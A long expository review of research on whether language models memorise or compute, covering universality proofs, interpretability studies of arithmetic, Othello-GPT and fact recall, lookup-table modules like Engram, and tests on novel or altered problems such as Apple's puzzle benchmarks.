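The successful prompt contains every rule, so at each step Llama 4 has to find the right row in a table and copy its output. A program that looked up the same 1,857 rows in a list would also pass the test. The universality comes from applying this transition table repeatedly to a string that can grow without limit. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* also proves that, in this loop, any language model that always gives the same output for the same window behaves like a Lag system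 with one rule for every possible window. The universality proof therefore shows that a finite table used in this loop can perform universal computation, and it is not evidence against the view that a language model is a finite table.

The loop also differs from ordinary decoding, in which a model writes the token that comes right after the text it has just read. Here the model reads from the front of the string and writes to the end, which may be millions of symbols away. If the loop dropped the oldest tokens instead, the system would be one of the finite Markov chains described earlier and could not be universal.

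### How much the codebook does

Lewandowski and colleagues then repeat the demonstration with untrained networks. These have random weights and can't follow a prompt, so the team uses a codebook instead. An encoder turns each symbol of the Lag system into a vector, and a decoder turns vectors back into symbols. The team trains the encoder and decoder on all 1,857 rules, keeping the random network frozen, until the network maps each pair of codes to the code for the right output.

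The search found a working codebook in every run once the vectors had 64 numbers each. It succeeded with 30 random settings of three kinds of network: one with attention, one that updates a running state, and one that adjusts some of its own weights as it reads. Some runs needed only about 1,000 rounds of training. The team concludes that training only makes a language model's existing computational power easier to use, by letting people write instructions in ordinary language.

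The random weights contain no information about this particular universal machine, so everything specific to it must come from the codebook. The outputs of the 1,857 rules amount to about 15,000 bits, and the codes for 249 symbols and the stop signal consist of 250 × 64 = 16,000 numbers, each with many bits. The encoder could therefore store the whole table in its choice of codes.

The frozen network is still needed to combine the two codes, because the encoder handles one symbol at a time and can't determine which output belongs to a pair. But three very different networks could all do this, which suggests that almost any fixed way of mixing two vectors would be enough if the codes were adjusted to suit it. One could test this by training codebooks for 1,857 rules with random outputs. If that worked equally well, the success would mainly show that codes can store a table, and would have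 little to do with universal computation.

Magen and colleagues' proof also changes the input before it reaches the neuron, but the change is the same for every circuit with the same size and number of inputs, so it can't contain the program. The program is in the neuron's weights. For the untrained networks, it is in the codebook, and for Llama 4 it is in the prompt. An untrained network can therefore be part of a universal computer, but this is a weaker claim than saying universal computation is "intrinsic" to it.

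### Arithmetic at every length

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with an unlimited context window and a chain of thought of any length.

The proof uses inputs with a part that can repeat, such as 1 + 1 + 1, where every extra "+ 1" changes the answer. If the model rounds all its numbers to four decimal places and spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, each token gets a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero once there are more than 20,000 tokens. Rounding also affects the numbers that encode each token's position. The widely used method that Qiao and colleagues study rotates vectors by an angle that depends on the position, and with rounded angles the pattern eventually repeats. As the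 sums get longer, there are eventually two of different lengths that the model can't distinguish. It begins its chain of thought with the same token for both, continues in the same way, and gives the same answer, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

Even without rounding, a single token has less influence in a longer text, because attention computes averages. Qiao and colleagues prove that, in a transformer with L layers reading n tokens, changing any one token except the last alters the final scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. With three layers, (ln n)^2/n falls from about 0.05 at 1,000 tokens to about 0.0002 at a million. But changing one digit of a sum changes the correct answer, however long the sum is. So a single transformer fails at arithmetic on long enough inputs if its preferred token must always lead the next best by some fixed margin.

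Without this margin, a tiny difference in scores would be enough, and Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with exact arithmetic could then run every program. They prove that training has probability zero of producing a transformer that succeeds, if each input has few acceptable chains of thought. The proof also assumes that training can end at a continuous range of weights, and that no single setting of them has a positive probability. They call this assumption reasonable, but it is false of real hardware, where each weight has only finitely many possible values, so the relevant result there is the one about fixed precision.

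Qiao and colleagues define an agent as a loop around two transformers with a memory outside both. The memory starts with the input. In each round, the first transformer determines whether to stop. If the loop continues, a simple tool fetches the part of the memory needed for the next step, the second transformer computes the step, and another tool writes the result back. They prove that for every Turing machine there is such an agent that gives the same outputs, using fixed precision and at most one more round than the machine has steps. The tools are the same for all machines. An agent built for a universal machine can run any program.

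The width of the transformers in this proof grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of symbols, which is the number of rows in the machine's transition table. The transformers supply the finite table, as Llama 4 does with its 1,857 rules, and the memory and the loop supply the rest of the machine.

Qiao and colleagues also compare three language models with and without such a loop on 1,300 arithmetic problems that have 1 to 30 operations. In the version with the loop, which they call an agent, one call to the model chooses the next operation, another carries it out, and a program keeps track of the expression. This raised GLM-4.5-Air's overall score from 72.9 to 83.4 percent. On problems with 30 operations, the three models gained 18, 23 and 35 percentage points. On short problems the agent was sometimes no better or worse, because it makes more calls and each one can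 go wrong. The results show that external memory helps, but they don't test the theorem, because 30 operations are far too few for the kind of precision loss in the proof to explain the errors.

### Why the results agree

"Transformers can run any program" and "no transformer can do arithmetic" are compatible because they concern different systems. The systems differ in whether they are a single model or a family with a different model for each input length, where the memory is, and how precise their internal arithmetic is.

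| Result | One model or a family | Where the memory is | Precision | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, one pass | One set of weights | Inside the network | Grows slowly with length | Only problems in TC0 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, chain of thought | One set of weights | Text in the context window | Grows slowly with length | All polynomial-time problems, in polynomially many steps |
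| Li and colleagues, first design | A family, wider for longer inputs | Text in the context window | Fixed | Textbook algorithms at nearly full speed |
| Magen and colleagues | A family, with more weights for longer inputs | Text that the neuron can read | No fixed limit | All polynomial-time problems |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | One model | A string outside the context window | Fixed | Any program |
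| Qiao and colleagues, transformer | One model | Text in an unlimited context window | Fixed | Not arithmetic at every length |
| Qiao and colleagues, agent | One agent, if it simulates a universal machine | A separate memory | Fixed | Any program |

The second and third columns explain most of the apparent conflict. In Lewandowski and colleagues' loop, Llama 4 reads only a fixed prompt and two symbols at each step, so the rounding errors that build up over long texts never arise. Their system is close to Qiao and colleagues' agent, with the growing string as its memory and an outer program that fetches two symbols at a time. Lewandowski and colleagues stress that they use no memory apart from the string, but the string is outside the context window and holds everything that changes from step to step.

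Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved in 2025 that a transformer with a constant number of bits can run any Turing machine if its context window is long enough for the computation. This is consistent with Qiao and colleagues' result. Li and Wang's system treats the text as a queue and drops the oldest tokens, so someone has to provide a longer window when a computation needs more memory.

Precision is harder to classify. Li, Svete and colleagues call models whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length "fully uniform", since the weights stay the same. Qiao and colleagues treat similar results as results about families of models, because a model that uses more digits for longer inputs is no longer the same model. The distinction matters less at realistic lengths, since the base-2 logarithm of 131,072 is 17 and hardware usually works with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. We can't work out from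 either kind of theorem the length at which a particular model will begin to fail; only tests on longer inputs can show that.

### Being able to compute and actually computing

A proof that a type of transformer cannot do something holds for all weights, so it applies to every trained model of that type. A proof that it can do something needs only one suitable set of weights, one prompt or one codebook, so it doesn't show what a particular trained model does when someone asks it a question.

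A transformer can also act as a lookup table. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Anej Svete and Ryan Cotterell that a transformer with a type of hard attention can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. The same kind of network can therefore carry digits in a loop or look up the last few tokens in a window table, and training determines which it does, if either.

Magen and colleagues' results suggest that what a model can learn depends on what its training data contain. If the examples include every intermediate step, an efficient method can learn a neuron that predicts the outputs of any given polynomial-time Turing machine. If they include only the inputs and final answers, no efficient method can learn every function that these machines compute, assuming that one-way functions exist. A model's architecture may therefore allow a procedure that training can't efficiently find, so one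 can't infer what a model has learned from its architecture alone. These results concern the hardest functions and a single neuron, so they don't show that transformers fail to learn school arithmetic from answers alone.

Lewandowski and colleagues go further, writing that the failures of language models on reasoning tests "cannot properly be attributed to inherent computational limitations" and blaming the prompts. This is true of a system with the outer loop, unlimited memory and a suitable prompt. But people who test a chat system usually give it a question and limited room to answer, without supplying 1,857 rules or a program for the task. A patient person with the same rules, a pencil and enough paper could run a chess program that beats the world champion, but we would learn nothing from that about how the person normally plays chess.

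Llama 4 could add 478 and 256 in several ways. It could simulate an adding program on the universal machine, although this would take an enormous number of passes. It could also carry the digits in its chain of thought, find every carry at once with attention, or recall the answer from its training data. All of these methods are possible and give 734, so we can't tell from the proofs or the answer which one it used.

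## What has been found inside trained models

A model that recalls the answer 734 should pass different numbers between its layers than a model that calculates it by carrying digits. Anyone with a model's weights can record these numbers, delete some of them, or replace them with numbers from a run on another input, and see how the answer changes. Researchers have used such experiments to explain very small networks almost completely, and to partly explain how large language models do particular tasks.

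### A network that memorised first and found a rule later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic operations and held back part of each table for testing. In one case the network got nearly all its training examples right within a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to do equally well on the held-out examples. They called this late improvement "grokking".

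In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. Their task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. A whole-input table for this task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 rows, one for each pair of numbers. The team trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of these rows.

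The rule that the network eventually used is easiest to picture as a dial with 113 marks. Each mark is 360/113, or about 3.19, degrees from the next, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. The two angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37. The dial takes care of subtracting 113, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles x and y with the identity

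cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The correct answer gets the highest possible score, which is 1.

38 would score 0.998 on this dial, almost as much as 37. The network avoids such near ties by using five dials, on which neighbouring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks apart. If all five dials counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2.

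Once the team knew the rule, they could measure how much the network relied on it during training. They removed the dials' contribution from the output and checked whether the network still got its training pairs right. If it did, it must have memorised them.

| Rounds of training | Answers to training pairs | Answers to other pairs | Effect of removing the dials on training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
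| Up to about 1,400 | Become correct | Wrong | Almost none |
| About 1,400 to 9,400 | Correct | Still mostly wrong | Grows steadily |
| About 9,400 to 14,000 | Correct | Become correct | Large |

The network therefore built up the rule gradually, long before its test scores improved. The scores improved only when the network also got rid of the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the rule. Training penalised large weights, and the rule needs smaller weights than thousands of separate answers do.

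This is the clearest known case of a network changing from memorising to computing, and its answers to the training pairs were correct both before and after the change. But the rule still starts from a small table of the 113 numbers' positions on the dials. The network has no token for 113 or anything larger, so it hasn't learned addition in general. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that some networks with a slightly different design get the same 12,769 answers using another rule, which averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

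### How language models add

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They first trained a stand-in network that approximates parts of the model using "features", units that are active on few inputs and are therefore easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. Then they followed each feature's influence on later ones.

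Researchers found that the model adds the two numbers along two main paths. One uses approximate values and activates features for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the model answers 95.

An estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick out the right number with a known last digit, so the model doesn't need to carry from column to column as the school method does. This fits the mixed view, since the model isn't recalling this particular sum, but its last-digit path is a small stored table with one entry for each pair of digits, much like the 200-row addition table without the carry.

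The feature for 6 and 9 also helps with addition that isn't written as a sum, such as predicting a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the team suppressed this feature and activated one for a different pair of digits, the last digit of the answer changed to match. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

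Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe language models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied several open models, including Llama 3, and found that about 1.5 percent of the neurons in each layer were enough for most of the arithmetic. Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to numbers with a particular remainder or pattern of digits. The correct answer comes from the combined effect of many neurons rather than from any single one.

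*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) instead describes a single formula, much like the one in the small network. In three open models, the vector for a number lies close to a helix, a circle stretched out into a spiral. The models use several circles at once, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The position around each circle gives the remainder when the number is divided by that circle's period, and the position along the spiral gives the number's size. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced internal vectors with points on the fitted helix, the models kept much of their ability to add. Most wrong answers by one of the models, GPT-J, were off by exactly 10, as one would expect if it got the last digit right and the size wrong.

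All three accounts find something that tracks the last digit, whether a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, Haiku's last-digit features, or some of the narrow rules. They also find separate information about the size of the result, and none finds a carry that moves through the columns. They disagree about whether the models have one formula or many separate rules. This may be partly because they describe the models at different scales, since many neurons that each cover a range of numbers can add up to a smooth wave.

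But the two descriptions predict different effects from disabling neurons. If a model uses many narrow rules, disabling the neurons for one range of answers should mainly affect sums in that range. Nikankin and colleagues found this pattern. Disabling neurons whose rules applied to a given problem did more harm than disabling the same number of other important neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not fully show how neurons combine the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum, the step the formula is supposed to explain. So the evidence that models represent numbers in trigonometric form is stronger than the evidence that they add with a trigonometric formula. All of these experiments used short numbers, so they do not show what the models do with long ones.

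### Othello-GPT

A similar dispute concerns a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names the square where a player put a disc. The network never receives the board or the rules, yet only about 0.01 percent of the next moves it rates most likely are illegal.

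To check whether the network was recalling games, the team trained another version without any game that starts with one of the four possible opening moves. This removed about a quarter of the game tree. On games with that opening, the new version made illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time. It can't have been retrieving the beginnings of these games, because none of them was in its training data. But it may still have been using a large collection of local rules. Discs change colour in the same way whatever the first move was, so rules learned from the other three quarters of the tree also work in the missing quarter.

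The team then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal vectors. It got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, compared with 26 percent when the team applied the same method to an untrained network. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that a much simpler probe works well if it is trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is black or white.

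A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. So Li and colleagues altered the internal vectors until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network's predictions changed to match the moves legal on the altered board, even for boards that can't occur in a legal game. The average number of prediction errors, measured against the altered board, fell from about 2.7 to about 0.1. This is good evidence that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to predict moves.

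A programmer would work out the board with one rule: start from the new disc, go in each of the eight directions, and turn over any trapped discs. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that many of the network's neurons instead handle special cases, such as a particular move together with particular discs on nearby squares. This is compatible with the evidence from altered boards, because many local rules can jointly produce an accurate board. They would always produce the same board as the programmer's rule if they covered every case, but any gaps would cause errors in rare positions that the general rule handles correctly.

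Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for such gaps in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using the idea behind the Myhill-Nerode argument that two sequences of moves leading to the same position should allow exactly the same continuations. A model trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly, even though most of its moves were legal. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so their games may give a network less information about the rules.

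### Recalling facts

Sums and board games have intermediate results, such as a last digit or the colour of a disc, that help with many different inputs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that there is nothing comparable to find when a model recalls an isolated fact. The team had studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. They narrowed the lookup down to about 50,000 neurons, in five layers of the small networks that transform the vector at each position, but could not explain how these neurons get from a name to a sport.

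They define pure memorisation as a task in which known cases don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. For instance, knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's. In such a task, no general property of the inputs predicts the answer, because if one did, known cases would help with new ones. An internal state can therefore represent an irrelevant property, such as having the first name George, or an arbitrary mixture of individual cases. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and other values for everyone else. The only full description of that neuron is the list of its outputs, which is a lookup table. The network adds up thousands of such lists, with weights that training has adjusted so that the correct sport scores highest.

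The conclusion follows almost automatically from the definition, so its importance depends on how many facts are purely memorised. The team accepts that the sports task isn't pure memorisation, since the last part of an athlete's name makes it possible to guess better than chance. They call such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are another example, since most nouns add an "s" but a speaker has to memorise "children". In these tasks, researchers can hope to find meaningful steps for the rule, but not for the exceptions.

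The argument also concerns only the lookup, and a model must first identify who the text is about. Cheng and colleagues, who designed Engram, reproduce an example from 2024 in which researchers translated a model's internal states into words as it processed "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, the first two layers represent Wales as a country in the United Kingdom. By the fourth layer the state represents a royal title, and by the sixth it represents Diana herself. These intermediate steps are meaningful, but they don't show how the network finds a fact about Diana once it has identified her.

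In 2026, researchers also studied lookup by hand-building a one-layer network that receives two tokens and has to return a label chosen at random for each pair, so it can only memorise. They assigned each label a set of neurons and chose weights that switch off the whole set whenever that label is correct. The sets overlap, but for most inputs every wrong label still has at least one active neuron, which counts against it. At 90 percent accuracy, trained networks of the same size store about ten times as many pairs. Training only the output weights reduces the gap to a factor of about 3.5. The hand-built network shows that such storage is possible, but trained networks probably work differently, since they seem to indicate the correct label with active neurons instead of inactive ones.

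### A transformer with a lookup table

Engram stores its entries in window tables, separately from the rest of the transformer. To measure its benefits, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same 262 billion tokens. Both models had the same number of active parameters per token, but one had 5.7 billion of its parameters in Engram's tables.

| Test | Without tables | With tables |
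|---|---|---|
| PopQA, little-known facts | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA, general trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH, competition problems | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Surprisingly, the tables helped more with reasoning than with little-known facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that the tables take over recognising names and common phrases, which frees the early layers for other work. In support, they found that the internal vectors at layer 5 of the model with tables are most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without them. The tables also helped with long texts. Of two models that predicted text equally well before extra training on long texts, the one with tables scored 97.0 at finding several items in a long text, compared with 84.2 for the one without.

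When the team switched off the tables in the trained model, it kept only 29 percent of its TriviaQA score, but 81 to 93 percent of its scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. This suggests that the model stores many of its facts in the tables and processes the text it is given mostly with attention. But the model trained without tables scored only 1.9 points lower on TriviaQA than the full model, so a transformer doesn't need tables to store trivia. Cheng and colleagues also warn that switching off a part that was always present during training may itself cause errors, because the model was never trained to work without it.

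DeepSeek later used Engram on a much larger scale. Its V4.1-Flash model has 196 billion parameters in the tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network, according to DeepSeek (2026). Chen and colleagues found that this model lost about 70 percent of its PopQA score without the tables. In the same test, they found that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar module, lost about a third of its score, so how much a model relies on its tables varies with its design and training.

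Chen and colleagues also measured the gates that set how strongly each entry counts. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate is 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The same entry can also count much more in one sentence than in another. One of the entries for "a good" has 57 times as much gate energy (the sum of the squared gates) in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". A list of the table's entries would therefore not be enough to predict the model's output.

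Some models learn to ignore such tables. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models whose gates closed during training, so that "removing the memory is close to free". The report suggests this happened because earlier layers already combined neighbouring tokens and too many unrelated phrases shared the same row. The tables have about 1.7 million rows each, compared with an average of about 16 million in V4.1-Flash. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) reports that in an image-generating model, most of the benefit came from the extra pathway through the network and little from the table's contents. We therefore can't assume that a network retrieves stored content just because its design includes a lookup table.

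### Four algorithms for one task

Whether training produces stored cases or a general method also depends on how varied the data are. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this with artificial sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence comes from a Markov chain whose state is the current symbol, so a window table with ten rows describes the chain completely. The team drew a fixed number of chains at random and trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from those chains alone. Park, Lubana and colleagues had found in 2024 that such a network can use four different algorithms:

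| Algorithm | Evidence it takes from the sequence | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| General, single symbols | How often each symbol has occurred | Repeats those frequencies |
| General, pairs | What has followed the current symbol so far | Repeats those frequencies |
| Memorising, single symbols | How often each symbol has occurred | Works out which training chain this is and uses its stored table |
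| Memorising, pairs | Which symbols have followed which | Works out which training chain this is and uses its stored table |

The memorising algorithms store chains rather than sequences, so they can predict a sequence that the network has never seen if it comes from a chain in the training data. They fail on a new chain, while the general algorithm for pairs still works.

All the networks started with the general algorithm for single symbols. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then began to memorise them, while those trained on more switched abruptly to the general algorithm for pairs. The switch was temporary for networks trained on up to about 7,000 chains, which memorised the chains after enough further training. Gibson and colleagues think networks of this size never memorise the chains when trained on more than 7,000. They estimated this limit from how long networks took to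 start memorising, and a second method gave a similar figure of about 5,000.

So these networks could generalise first and memorise later, the reverse of what happened in modular addition. The order depends on which solution training favours. In modular addition, memorising the training pairs and applying the rule both give correct answers on all of them, and the penalty on large weights favours the rule. With a limited number of chains, memorising gives better predictions on the training data, because recognising a known chain takes fewer symbols than estimating its probabilities from scratch.

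Gibson and colleagues showed that the threshold of 94 results from two algorithms forming at different speeds, not from a limit on what the network can store. Slowing the learning of the general algorithm roughly doubled the threshold. Labelling each sequence with the chain it came from, which made memorising easier, raised the threshold about tenfold. The same architecture can therefore memorise or generalise on the same data, depending on which algorithm forms first.

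The team also traced how the networks carry out these algorithms. In the general algorithm for pairs, attention in the first layer copies each symbol to the next position. If the current symbol is A, attention in the second layer finds earlier positions that hold a copied A and averages the symbols there. After A C B A D A, for example, it finds C and D, which have each followed A once, and gives them equal probability. Researchers first identified this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models.

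In the memorising algorithm for pairs, the second layer averages information about all neighbouring pairs into a single vector that identifies the chain. A later part of the network combines this vector with the current symbol to predict the next one. To test this explanation, the team took the vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted the next symbol using the first chain's table, even though its input came from the second chain.

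However, this second mechanism doesn't always memorise. In a simplified version, the team found that training on enough different chains leads the vector to carry the pair frequencies themselves, if it is large enough to hold them. The network then predicts new chains correctly. So researchers who find such a mechanism still need to find out what its vectors represent before they can tell whether it looks up stored tables or computes from the text.

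### What interventions can show

*Representation in large language models* suggests testing whether an internal state plays a causal role by changing it and checking whether behaviour changes in a way that fits what the state supposedly represents. The experiments on Othello boards and Markov chains meet this standard well, because the researchers could predict the specific new output. A fall in accuracy is much weaker evidence, since almost any damage to a network can cause one.

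A small effect from removing a part also doesn't prove that the part was unimportant in the intact model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when researchers disabled one layer of a language model, later layers partly made up for the loss.

Replacing internal states can also give a misleading picture of how a model ordinarily does a task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a replacement can produce the predicted change in output by activating a pathway that is normally inactive.

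In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues changed weights in a single layer so that a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They chose the layer using a tracing method meant to show where the model stores the fact. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that this tracing hardly predicts which layer is best to edit. A successful edit to a layer is therefore not good evidence that the model stored the fact there.

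Another way to test an explanation is to keep only the parts of the network it includes and measure how well the network still works. In modular addition, the five dials account for nearly all of the network's performance. For the Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues' circuits retained much of the original performance after small adjustments. Nobody has come close to such a result for everything a large language model does. Anthropic's researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their stand-in network produced the same next token as the original model only about half the time, so for individual prompts they had to add correction terms that they could not interpret. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given and doesn't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another.

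## How models behave on inputs they cannot have stored

Researchers can trace only part of what happens inside a large language model, but they can test the whole model from outside. If it solves a problem whose answer it can't have stored, it must be doing more than looking up complete answers. Researchers make such problems in four main ways, though in each case the model may still have stored something that helps.

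| Kind of test | Why the model can't have stored the answer | What it may have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases from a huge set, such as products of two 20-digit numbers | The training data can contain only a tiny share of the cases | Similar cases, or a rough rule that usually works |
| Problems written after training | They did not exist yet | Older problems with the same solution |
| Altered versions of known problems | The changes lead to a different answer | A solution template that works with new numbers |
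| Inputs longer than any in training | The training data had no case of that length | Answers to shorter parts of the problem |

A stored example similar to the input hardly helps with parity, because changing one letter always changes the answer. It can help a lot with school maths problems, because many of them can be solved by the same steps with different numbers. Outsiders can't easily control for length when testing commercial models, because they don't know how long the longest training examples were.

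### Numbers written as words

Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, trained small transformers on the whole numbers from zero to two million, written out in English. In most of the experiments, they used only a sample of a tenth of the numbers for training. The transformers soon wrote correctly formed numbers more than 99 percent of the time. They also learned a distribution whose probability rises and falls every ten numbers, since a number's last word usually shows where it is in the cycle.

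The models failed when a number's probability depended on whether it was divisible by 3. A short rule would have been enough here too. It replaces each word with its remainder after division by 3, ignores "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and adds up the remainders. "Twenty seven" gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is divisible by 3, and so is 27. A transition table with three states can keep track of this sum, but no single word determines the answer.

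The transformers also gave too much probability to numbers such as "one", which often occur inside longer numbers like "one hundred and six". A system that relies on common word sequences would probably make this error. However, these were small networks, and longer training might have changed the result. The network that learned addition modulo 113 found its rule only long after it had memorised its training examples.

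### New questions and altered ones

GSM8K is a widely used set of school maths problems, and many models may have trained on its questions and answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested models on GSM1k, a new set of problems in the same style. Accuracy fell by up to 13 percent in some model families, notably Phi and Mistral, but hardly at all in the leading GPT and Claude models.

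Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was moderate (r² = 0.32). Zhang and colleagues therefore think that memorised test questions explain only part of the gap. Developers may also have collected training data that resembled the test, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it. Many of the most affected models could still solve new problems, but these were deliberately similar to the old ones, so a model that had stored enough solution templates could also solve them.

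In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, which usually lowered models' scores. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered them much more, by up to 65 percent. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Nearly every number in an ordinary school problem matters, so subtracting the five would be correct in a similar but more common kind of problem. The retrieval view predicts this kind of error.

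By 2025, developers had trained "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American maths competition for school students. The models did worse on the 2025 problems, although human contestants did better on the 2025 ones than on the 2024 ones. The 2024 problems may have been in the models' training data, but the researchers couldn't rule out other explanations. They turned to puzzles because they could make these harder without changing the rules.

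### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In the other puzzles, models had to swap coloured checkers along a line, rearrange stacks of blocks, or take pairs of actors and agents across a river. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

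Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and other models, with 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. The team concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

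If a model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapses as disks are added, that is not enough to show that it memorised solutions, because a model that follows the right procedure with a constant error rate will also collapse. Suppose it gets each move right 99 percent of the time. It will solve five disks, which take 31 moves, 73 percent of the time (0.99^31), eight disks 8 percent of the time, and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts.

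Two other findings are harder to explain this way. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, but only after move 100 with ten. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest solution for twelve disks are the solution for ten, so a fixed procedure with a steady error rate would get about equally far in both. Claude also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training. That would be consistent with retrieval, but the river puzzle also needs more search, since several moves are often possible and some lead to dead ends.

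The most widely shared reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by Claude Opus. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Its objections still deserve an answer:

- **Impossible puzzles.** The first version of the Apple paper included river puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Apple accepted this and removed them, but points out that models already failed with three pairs.
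- **Output length.** A move takes about 10 tokens, so 15 disks would need about 328,000, far more than the limit of 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,550. Lawsen's revised version accepts that models failed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop early. That would explain an unfinished list but not a wrong move, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.
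- **Code.** When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves 15 disks, they wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

The last objection shows that the models could state a general method. But Tower of Hanoi programs appear in many textbooks, so a model could have recited one. Shojaee and colleagues make the same point when they explain why they did not allow tools. Lawrence Chan, who sees generalisation as a continuation of memorisation, replies that people use language models together with code interpreters, so it makes little sense to judge the model alone. This is a good reason to test the whole system to find out what it can do for users, but such a test doesn't show whether the model itself can carry out the steps.

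To test whether random sampling caused the errors, Apple also made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token. The model still failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18.2 percent of the time with sampling.

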